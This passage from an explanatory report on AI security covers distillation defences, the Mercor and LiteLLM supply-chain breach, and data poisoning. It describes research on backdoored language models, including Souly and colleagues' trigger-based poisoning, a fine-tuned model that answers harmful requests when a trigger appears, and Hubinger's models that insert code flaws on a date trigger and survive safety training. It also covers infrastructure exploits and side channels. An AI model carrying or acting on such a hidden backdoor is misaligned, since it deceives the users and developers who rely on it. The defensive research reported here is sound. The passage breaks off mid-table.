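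Another defence is to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by slightly changing the probabilities from which the model picks each token. The model's reasoning still leads to good answers, but a student model trained on that reasoning learns much less from it. Javaheri and colleagues caution that researchers usually test such defences straight after distillation, and that some fail once the student is trained further with reinforcement learning.

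The agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspected copiers without telling them. An honest customer suspected by mistake would be paying for poor answers with no way of finding out. SecureWorld notes that heavy business use and benchmark testing can look much like distillation.

The evidence so far suggests only that defences can make copying slower and more expensive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more hopeful, telling reporters in July that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

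### A distilled copy and a stolen one

| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | Training data that passes on some of the model's abilities | The model itself |
| What the copier still needs | A student model, engineers and chips for training | Chips to run it |
| What the victim can see | Every request, though each may look innocent | Possibly nothing, if the transfer goes unnoticed |
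| Main defences | Account checks, pattern detection, rate limits, hidden reasoning | Access controls, upload limits, confidential computing |
| After the next release | The copier can start on the new model at once | The thief has to break in again or still have access |

For any single model, weight theft is a more serious loss than distillation. It also makes distillation easier, since a thief who runs the stolen model can query it without limits, read all of its reasoning and see the exact probability of every token.

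Distillation is far easier to attempt, and the victim is more likely to detect it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Proving that a finished model is a copy is harder, because models trained on the same public text can also resemble each other.

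## Attacks on training data, and altered weights

A competitor that distils a model gets training data generated by that model. The data the developer used to train the model can be worth more, and outside suppliers hold much of it.

Anyone can collect public web pages, so a thief gains little by stealing them. Other training data is harder to obtain. Developers license books, music and news archives, and pay people to mark the better of a model's answers, which is called human feedback. They also pay doctors, lawyers and engineers to write difficult problems with worked answers. The instructions for this work are valuable too, because they describe in plain language what the developer wants the model to do. A supplier that hires these workers also has to keep personal records on everyone it pays.

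Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits such experts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Sacra's *Mercor*, an investment research profile, estimates that by October 2026 the company's gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $760 million at the end of 2025.

### The Mercor breach

The breach at Mercor in March 2026 started with LiteLLM, a free third-party library that connects applications to AI services. Programmers download it tens of millions of times a month. Hackers known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, and obtained the login of someone who could publish new versions of LiteLLM. On March 24 they published two versions containing malware, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware searched each computer for passwords and cloud keys and sent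 them to a website with an address resembling LiteLLM's.

Forty minutes was long enough because many companies' software automatically installs the newest version of each library it uses. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. Companies that had pinned the library to a specific version were safe unless they upgraded that day.

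Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data. How much they took is disputed. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed up to 4 terabytes, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Hausfeld, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, writes in *Mercor Data Breach* that a lawsuit against the company divides this into about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates' records. If these figures are right, the intruder copied out about 600 gigabytes a day for a week, and the total was about the size of a model with two trillion 16-bit weights.

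Mercor (2026) reported in June that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The figure in the lawsuit is more than 40,000 people, which is compatible with Mercor's statement because 40,000 is less than 1 percent of five million.

It is less clear whether the thieves got AI companies' training secrets. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that they may have reached details of how Mercor's customers select and label data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but carried on. Mercor's own investigation found a "very limited" effect on customers, because many of them have the experts work on the customer's platform instead of Mercor's. That is plausible, but Mercor has a strong interest in reassuring its customers.

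By July, after the breach, Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from October 2025, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). According to the article's headline, Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach, but Mercor says all the leading AI companies have since given it more work.

Suppliers can also expose data without being hacked. Scale AI, another large supplier, kept project materials for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider found 85 such documents, some marked confidential, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Anyone with the link could also edit some of them, so an outsider could have changed the materials contractors worked from.

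A theft can also reveal where a developer got its data. A hacker who broke into the music generator Suno in November 2025 reportedly took source code showing that the company had scraped audio from YouTube Music, Deezer and other sites, according to SC Media's *Suno AI music generator reportedly hacked, source code allegedly reveals data scraping* (2026). Record companies argue that such scraping is illegal, so the legal consequences may matter more to Suno than the loss of the code.

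### From planted text to a backdoor

Someone who can change training data, and not just read it, can try data poisoning, which means planting material in the data so that the trained model misbehaves. Because a model that misbehaved all the time would soon be found out, the attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase.

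The attack exploits ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to make each correct next token more likely. If nonsense follows the same rare phrase in several hundred documents, these adjustments gradually link the phrase to nonsense. Clean documents don't contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the link. The finished model writes normally until the phrase appears in its input.

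Attackers can plant text in many places. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. That would be 0.27 percent of all the text in one common training dataset.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. This implied that large models were safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned samples.

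The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text for each weight. Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

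To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average of −ln q, the penalty used in training. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among, so it rises steeply when the text becomes nonsense. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

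With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents it failed.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the training data, as was previously assumed, the largest model would require about 155,000 poisoned documents rather than 250, which one person could write.

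Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. They saw the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

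### How far the result extends to harmful behaviour

Writing nonsense is close to harmless. The researchers chose it because they could measure it in a model that had completed only the first stage of training, before it learns to follow instructions. An attacker would more likely want a model that leaks data or writes insecure code, and such behaviour may take more examples to teach. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than today's leading ones. The number of examples needed stayed constant from 600 million to 13 billion weights, which is a good reason to expect something similar in larger models, but this is an extrapolation.

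In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on a mixture of ordinary requests, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing the trigger paired with helpful answers. The model learned to answer harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. It still refused when the prompt contained a phrase that resembled the trigger, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The researchers found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

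To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker needs access to it, and it is usually harder to reach than the web. But companies buy much of that data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might get hired as one. There is much less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to plant web pages.

A backdoor planted in web text also has to survive the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant. When the researchers continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

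Earlier results on whether backdoors survive later training are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that make a model output nonsense survived two common kinds of later training, in models of up to 7 billion weights. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. However, the researchers trained the models directly to behave this way instead of planting documents among billions of others.

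### Changing the weights after training

An intruder who can overwrite a weight file can alter the model without poisoning any data. They can fine-tune a backdoor into a copy and replace the original with it, or they can edit the weights directly. Researchers have methods for finding the weights that store a particular fact and changing only those. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used one of these methods on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The altered model scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard test. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a slightly misspelt version of the developer's name.

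Most users of open models would not notice such a change. They rarely compare a file with the developer's original, and an ordinary test is unlikely to include a question about that one fact.

Opening a malicious model file can give an attacker control of the computer, even if the model is never used. Python programmers long saved models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer. In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when loaded, although some may have been other researchers' experiments.

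A safer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of their arrangement. Since early 2025, PyTorch has also blocked arbitrary instructions in pickle files by default. These changes close one route of attack, but some models come with their own program code, which users have to run separately. A safe format also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

### Flipping one bit in a GPU's memory

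An attacker can alter weights without writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and reading the same rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that Rowhammer also works on a GPU. Their attack, GPUHammer, produced eight bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. A single well-placed flip reduced the accuracy of an image recognition model from about 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

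One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit weight has one sign bit, five bits for its scale (the exponent) and ten for its digits. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent 01110. If the first exponent bit flips to 1, the weight becomes 32,768, which is 65,536 times its proper value. A number that large swamps everything the later layers calculate.

GPUHammer is better suited to sabotage than to planting a backdoor, because a backdoor would need bit flips in particular places. The accuracy result comes from image models, so it does not show what one bit flip would do to a large language model.

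Error-correcting memory is a good defence. It stores a few extra bits with each block of data, which the chip uses to detect and repair a single flipped bit. Owners of the A6000 have to switch it on, and it can slow inference by up to 10 percent and use about 6 percent of the memory. The researchers found no flips on the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with a different type of memory. Several flips in the same block can defeat simple error correction, but they are much harder to produce.

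### Why tests cannot rule out a backdoor

Testing a model on ordinary prompts can miss a backdoor that responds only to an attacker's trigger. If the model answers a million prompts without misbehaving, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million prompts of the same kind. That bound does not apply to prompts containing the trigger. The model could misbehave on one in a billion prompts from ordinary users and on every prompt in which the attacker uses the trigger.

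The developer cannot try every possible trigger either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ phrases of five tokens, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. The trigger may also be something other than a phrase, such as a date or a writing style.

In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can give a model a backdoor whose trigger works like a digital signature, so only the holder of a private key can produce an input that activates it. Anyone who could find such an input by querying the model could also forge signatures, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The proof concerns models that sort inputs into classes, and an attacker need not build a backdoor this way, but it rules out any general test that catches every backdoor by querying the model.

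Inspecting a model's internal calculations may reveal more than examining its answers. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a very simple detector could predict almost perfectly when the code-writing models described above were about to misbehave, based on their internal activity. The researchers had built those backdoors themselves, and cautioned that the detector might not work on backdoors that arise in other ways. Such methods are worth using, but a clean result from them doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor either.

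### Screening data and recording its origin

Because backdoors are so hard to find once they are in a model, developers try to keep poisoned data out of training. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for isolating all outside data until it has passed both automated screening and human review. They treat data much like hardware from a supplier, because either can carry an attack planted earlier in the supply chain. They also warn that attacks on software and training data could do more damage if coordinated.

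People cannot review much of a training set. Reading the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would take one person more than 6,000 working years. Spot checks are also likely to miss poisoned documents. If all the documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the training set would contain about 155 million, and a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 15 percent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

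Most screening has to be automatic, and it does make attacks harder. If a filter removes 99 percent of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000 to get 250 through, which is harder to do unnoticed. Filters could easily catch the random text in the 2025 study, but would struggle with a backdoor taught through fluent text. Bouaziz and colleagues showed in 2025 that poisoned documents can work without containing the response the attacker wants, so a filter that looks for that response would miss them. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they list whether reliable detection is possible as an open question.

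Another defence is to keep a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. If each entry includes a hash, the developer can also check that the data has not changed. Carlini and colleagues showed why this is needed for large image collections that consist only of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had lapsed, and for $60 they could have bought enough of them to replace 0.01 percent of the images in a collection. Checking each image against a hash recorded with its address would expose the swap, but it would also reject images that the site's owner had only resized.

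Provenance records are most useful after a breach. An intruder who spent a week inside a supplier might have altered answers as well as copied them. Mercor reported no such changes. A developer with good records could compare its files with copies from before the intrusion and remove anything doubtful. If it had already trained a model on the altered data, it would probably have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

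### Signing models

Signing a model protects users against most later changes, including swapped files, edited weights and lookalike uploads. Users have to check the signature against a public key from a trustworthy source, because an impostor can sign a file with their own key. The check normally happens when a machine loads the file, so it does not detect a bit that flips in memory afterwards.

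In the attack on LiteLLM, the malicious versions came through the project's genuine publishing account, so a user who checked only where the package came from would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the package with the project's public source code, which was untouched, would have exposed the added malware. LiteLLM made this comparison for its earlier releases and published their hashes. It has also begun to sign some releases.

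Model weights are harder to check in this way. Nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, and repeating a large training run to see whether it produces the same file would be very expensive. Even without tampering, a repeat would usually give slightly different weights because of rounding. A company can instead digitally sign the dataset, the training program, every checkpoint and the final file. If an intruder then altered a checkpoint, its signature would no longer match, unless the intruder also had the signing key. The signatures would not reveal data that was poisoned before the dataset was signed.

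## Attacks on the software and hardware that serve models

A digital signature shows that a server has loaded the right weights, but it does not protect them if an intruder later takes over the server. Serving a large model also requires a lot of other software, much of it only a few years old. Some attackers can learn part of a conversation without breaking in, by observing the size and timing of the model's answers.

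### A request's path through the servers

After the gateway accepts a user's question, a scheduler assigns it to a machine. On that machine, a program called the inference engine turns the question into tokens and sends the calculations to the accelerator. The engine caches some intermediate results to avoid recomputing them.

| Stage | What an intruder could read | What they could change | What they could halt |
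|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Questions and answers passing through | Filters, and which model answers | Every request |
| Scheduler | Passwords and keys that jobs use | The programs on every machine it manages | The whole cluster |
| Inference engine | Weights and conversations | Answers | The model on that machine |
| Accelerator | Weights and conversations in its memory | Individual weights | Calculations on that server |
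| Cache | Recent prompts, usually indirectly | Stored results, and so later answers | Nothing, though clearing it slows the service |
| Logs | Past conversations | Evidence of the break-in | Monitoring |

The scheduler is an especially valuable target because it starts programs on other machines, so an attacker who controls it can usually control those machines too.

### Messages that can run as programs

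Companies often spread a large model over several machines, which constantly exchange messages. In 2024, researchers at the security firm Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for running models, read such messages with pickle, the format that makes some model files dangerous to open, and didn't check who had sent them. An outsider who could reach the server over the network could send it a message containing code, which the server would run.

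Meta fixed this in October 2024 by switching to JSON, a format that holds only data. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that several other inference engines had the same flaw because programmers copied code from one project to the next. The faulty file in the engine SGLang, for example, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", a reference to another popular engine. vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their versions in May 2025, and the software company Modular followed in June. When Oligo published its account, SGLang had only partial fixes and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had none.

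Oligo also found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet, some clearly on working inference servers. The total may include servers that aren't vulnerable, since other software uses the same messaging system. Oligo describes no break-ins through this flaw except its own demonstrations.

### Cluster managers open to the internet

Criminals have made much more use of a weakness in Ray, free software that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray runs jobs that users submit, but for years it did not check who submitted them, so anyone who could reach a Ray server over the internet could run programs on it. Anyscale, which makes Ray, does not regard this as a flaw. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the company's position that Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks.

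By late 2023, attackers were exploiting exposed Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo describe a second campaign by a different group. The campaign, which they discovered in November 2025, may have begun in September 2024. The intruders used Ray's own scheduling functions to start their mining program on every machine in a cluster. They usually took only about 60 percent of the processing power to avoid attention, and they shut down rival gangs' miners. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one connection into a cluster stay open for 22 hours.

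Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count is rough. Elsewhere, their post gives "over 200,000" and calls this a tenfold increase, which would imply about 20,000 earlier. Some of the servers are decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised.

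Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced a built-in check that rejects any request without a secret token. The check is off by default in Ray 2.52.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* listed this default as a vulnerability until the body that assigned the number withdrew the record, on the grounds that the default fits Anyscale's security model.

Version 2.52.0 did fix a separate Ray flaw that let attackers run their own code. On August 17, 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026). The fix had been available for more than eight months by then. Ray is often included in other AI software, so some companies may not know they have it.

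### Escaping from a container on a shared GPU

Cloud companies often let several customers share a machine by giving each one a container, a package with its own programs and files. Containers start quickly and waste little capacity, but they all use the host machine's operating system. A customer who breaks out of a container and takes control of the host can access the other customers' data and models.

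In May 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz reported such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper took some of its settings from the container, so a malicious customer could make it load their own code. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, three lines in the container's build file were enough to do this. NVIDIA released a fix in July. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Wiz thought it could have affected thousands of organisations.

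An attacker could rent space on the vulnerable machine, so it did not have to be visible from the internet. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before, and had used other container escapes to reach customers' data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as a virtual machine, which has its own operating system.

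Even without an escape, one customer may find another's data in a GPU's memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this can happen if the system does not clear the memory properly between jobs.

### The controller below the operating system

In their draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware is the software built into a device, and starts before the operating system. Malicious code there can survive replacement of the operating system or even the disk, and ordinary security software, which runs on top of the operating system, may never detect it.

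The baseboard management controller is the most exposed example, because administrators use it to control a server remotely. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, widely used controller software from AMI. An attacker could make a request appear to come from the server itself, and the controller would accept it without a login. AMI released a fix that month. By then, researchers had found more than 1,000 servers with exposed MegaRAC controllers, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*.

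CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025. It was the first management controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing confirms that attackers had used the flaw, but not that they had used it against an AI data centre.

Most controllers accept new firmware only if it has the manufacturer's digital signature. Researchers at the security firm Binarly repeatedly got around this check on Supermicro servers. A firmware file included a table listing which parts of the file the signature covered, and an attacker could edit the table. The researchers moved the genuine, signed code to an unused part of the file, pointed the table at it, and put their own code where the controller would run it. The controller checked the genuine code, so the signature was still valid.

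Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025, but Binarly bypassed it and then bypassed the second fix. In *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), Binarly found that the third fix, from January 2026, worked. Ivanov still had reservations, because Supermicro had not replaced its signing key and because the new check on one of the two boards ran inside the controller's own operating system, where an intruder with full control could bypass it.

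The attack required administrator access to the controller, so it would be most useful to someone who already has that access and wants to keep it. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that a customer who rented a whole server could leave malicious firmware on it for the next customer.

### Sabotage and loss of service

Eclypsium warns that an intruder who reaches the management controllers could raise the voltage until the hardware breaks, or keep thousands of servers restarting until staff intervene in person. It gives no example of either happening in an AI data centre.

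Training is particularly easy to disrupt because thousands of chips work on the same calculation. Guo and Tomlinson note that one failed machine can set off a chain of failures that halts a weeks-long run. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, an older data-centre GPU, at $3–4 an hour, so halting 10,000 of them for a day would waste $720,000 to $960,000. Checkpoints limit the damage to the work done since the last save, unless the intruder can delete them.

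Data centres already need to recover from broken chips. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique in which the surviving machines redo only the calculations that a failed machine lost, instead of returning to a checkpoint. This works well for accidental failures, but a saboteur can wait for the run to recover and attack again, or attack the machines that manage the recovery.

Small errors may be worse than a complete halt, because they can go unnoticed. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests but occasionally produce wrong results without warning, a problem called silent data corruption. These errors can spoil training data or a model's answers. The usual defences are to test chips regularly and repeat important calculations on different hardware. Repetition would also catch sabotage on one machine, but if an intruder had altered both machines in the same way, their results would still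 match.

Attackers outside the data centre can also interrupt a service by flooding it with expensive requests or by attacking its power and cooling systems.

### Guessing a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi network, can see a pattern of message sizes and pauses that varies with the topic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) identifies oppressive governments as a particular concern.

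In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how well this works on 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to each model 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question that were not used in training.

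Each program's score combines the share of money-laundering conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 100 percent. The best program scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives the figure as above 98 percent, but the results table does not support this.) Scores were lower on Google's Gemini models, at 82–84 percent, and on Amazon's Nova models, at 71–78 percent.

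In real surveillance the topic would be rare, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. They projected that, for 17 models, an attacker would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. For several models, the share of correct alarms drops straight from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the watcher tries to find half the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce that drop. If the test was that small, finding no false alarms is still compatible with a true rate of up to 13 in 10,000. At that rate, a watcher scanning 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them on the topic, could find 200 of those but also raise nearly 13,000 false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection. But their programs improved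 with more training data, and a watcher could combine several conversations by the same person.

They tested three fixes, and the results for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to them, were:

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing visible |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
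| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. They think random text probably makes the attack impractical for now. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have introduced defences, and there was no sign anyone had used the attack outside research, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*.

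Speculative decoding causes a similar leak. When the small model drafts several tokens correctly, they arrive together, so the pattern of arrivals shows which parts of an answer were easy to predict. A study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* used this pattern to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, a much easier task than working out an unknown prompt. When the model's answers varied little, the attack was right more than 75 percent of the time against all four versions of speculative decoding. With more varied answers, accuracy ranged from 24 to almost 100 percent, compared with 2 percent for random guessing.

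### Guessing prompts from a shared cache

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can start its answer. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so inference engines cache the results of this processing and reuse them. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the engines look up these results by the text alone, regardless of which customer sent it. A prompt whose beginning is already cached gets its first token sooner. An outsider can therefore send a guess, time the reply and learn whether someone else recently sent a prompt that starts the same way.

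The engine divides prompts into blocks and gives each block a label calculated from its text and the previous block's label. A match must therefore start at the first word but can end after any block, which lets the attacker guess a prompt in stages. If a clinic's prompts follow a fixed form with three blanks, each with 20 likely entries, guessing the blanks one at a time takes at most 60 tries, compared with up to 8,000 (20³) for guessing all three at once. This requires each blank to fall in a different block.

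*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) summarises early attacks on caches. One recognised 99 percent of cached prompts with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, and another recovered 62 percent of prompts exactly in a medical test. The paper also measures how this leakage changes on a busy server.

Abu Bakar tested a live server running a model with 8 billion weights on one small NVIDIA machine. In paired requests, the cached one was faster 79 percent of the time. This fell to 63 percent when two programs sent other requests in the background, and more background load made no clear further difference. An attacker can offset some of this noise by repeating the test. If the results are independent, a majority vote over nine tests is right about 98 percent of the time on the quieter server and 80 percent on the busier one. Repeating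 a test is awkward, however, because the attacker's first guess also goes into the cache.

A busy server makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of the leak also depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model and the hardware, so a result from one system may not apply to another.

Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers, but the server must repeat work it could have shared. Newer designs try to keep most of the savings. SafeKV, for example, separates only sensitive text. On one large model, it reduced the extra wait for the first token from 50 to 12 percent, according to Abu Bakar's summary. *Mirage* (2026) keeps a shared cache but disguises the timing of replies when it detects the pattern of requests that guessing produces. This depends on recognising the attack, which separate caches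 don't need to do.

### A chip that leaks its model over Wi-Fi

An attacker could also tamper with the hardware before the customer buys it. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made by its designer, its manufacturer or someone who has bribed them.

Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, built one for small devices that run AI models and have Wi-Fi. Each Wi-Fi transmission, or frame, starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver tune in. Their Trojan changes this pattern very slightly to encode one byte of the model's weights. Ordinary receivers work normally, while an attacker within Wi-Fi range collects the bytes. The number of frames needed is

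frames = (number of weights × bits per weight) / (8 × hidden bytes per frame)

The design with the Trojan used only about 1 percent more of the chip's logic than the original. Radio noise corrupts some of the stolen weights, but the attacker can record the model several times and take the most common value of each bit. With a good connection, the largest of the four models leaked within two hours.

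All four models were small, and the prototype did not include an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The method would be far too slow to steal a large model. A terabyte of weights would need a trillion frames, or about 32 years at 1,000 frames a second. Servers in data centres also normally communicate by cable.

A Trojan that leaked an encryption key would be more worrying, because a 32-byte key would fit in 32 frames. Earlier research on hidden radio channels was mostly about stealing keys. Guo and Tomlinson consider the supply chain for AI hardware poorly secured, partly because demand has shortened development times for new products. The experiment shows that such a Trojan is possible, but not how likely one is in a data-centre chip.

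### Why monitoring struggles

Security teams usually look for unusual behaviour, such as a computer that suddenly copies a large amount of data. Machines in an AI data centre do this all day as they load weights, save checkpoints and exchange results. On a network that moves 100 gigabytes a second, copying a 2-terabyte model to another machine takes 20 seconds and may look just like saving a checkpoint.

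Inspecting all this traffic would slow down the work. Much of it also passes directly between the memories of different machines, bypassing the operating systems where monitoring software normally runs. Frequent hardware failures regularly cause false alarms. Guo and Tomlinson say that accelerators and their software often lack sufficient monitoring. In the second Ray campaign, the dashboard of one compromised cluster showed GPU use at 0 percent while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory.

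Traffic leaving the data centre is easier to watch because there is less of it and it passes through fewer points. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites may limit data rates in both directions.

### NIST's recommendations

Guo and Tomlinson found no established security standards specifically for AI data centres. Their draft is a first step towards some, and it groups its advice under six headings:

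- Protect the access zone, by logging requests and answers, screening prompts and providing enough capacity for surges.
- Monitor who uses data and models, and how machines communicate with one another.
- Check every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network, and use hardware that can verify its own software.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions.
- Design jobs to continue when hardware fails.
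- Build security and testing into a data centre from the start.

Continuous checks, known as zero trust, would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs to Ray or sending messages to the vulnerable inference engines. They would do less against NVIDIAScape, where the attacker could be a customer with permission to run a container.

The draft seems too confident in hardware verification. Guo and Tomlinson say that a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it starts, is effective against firmware attacks. But Binarly's altered firmware ran on one Supermicro board whether or not that protection was on. The protection also depends on correctly written checks, which took Supermicro three attempts.

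Full logs of prompts and answers help a security team reconstruct an attack, but they also give an intruder private conversations to steal. The draft does not set a time limit for keeping the logs.

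## AI systems as intruders and as defenders

Most of the attacks on serving software began with a flaw in a program. An intruder has to find the flaw, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden), and then move from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable. AI has made all of this faster and cheaper, though the evidence is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

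### Turning fixes into attacks

A published fix helps attackers as well as users, because comparing the old program with the new one shows where the flaw was. This used to be slow work for specialists, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of the 25 such flaws that the security firm Mandiant looked at in 2020 took a month or more to exploit.

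Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude models the fixes for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code and for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. The models first had to crash the unfixed program by triggering the right flaw. They then had to write a full exploit that ran their own code in Firefox's engine or gave an ordinary Windows account complete control of the system.

| Fixes for | Model | Crashes | Full exploits |
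|---|---|---|---|
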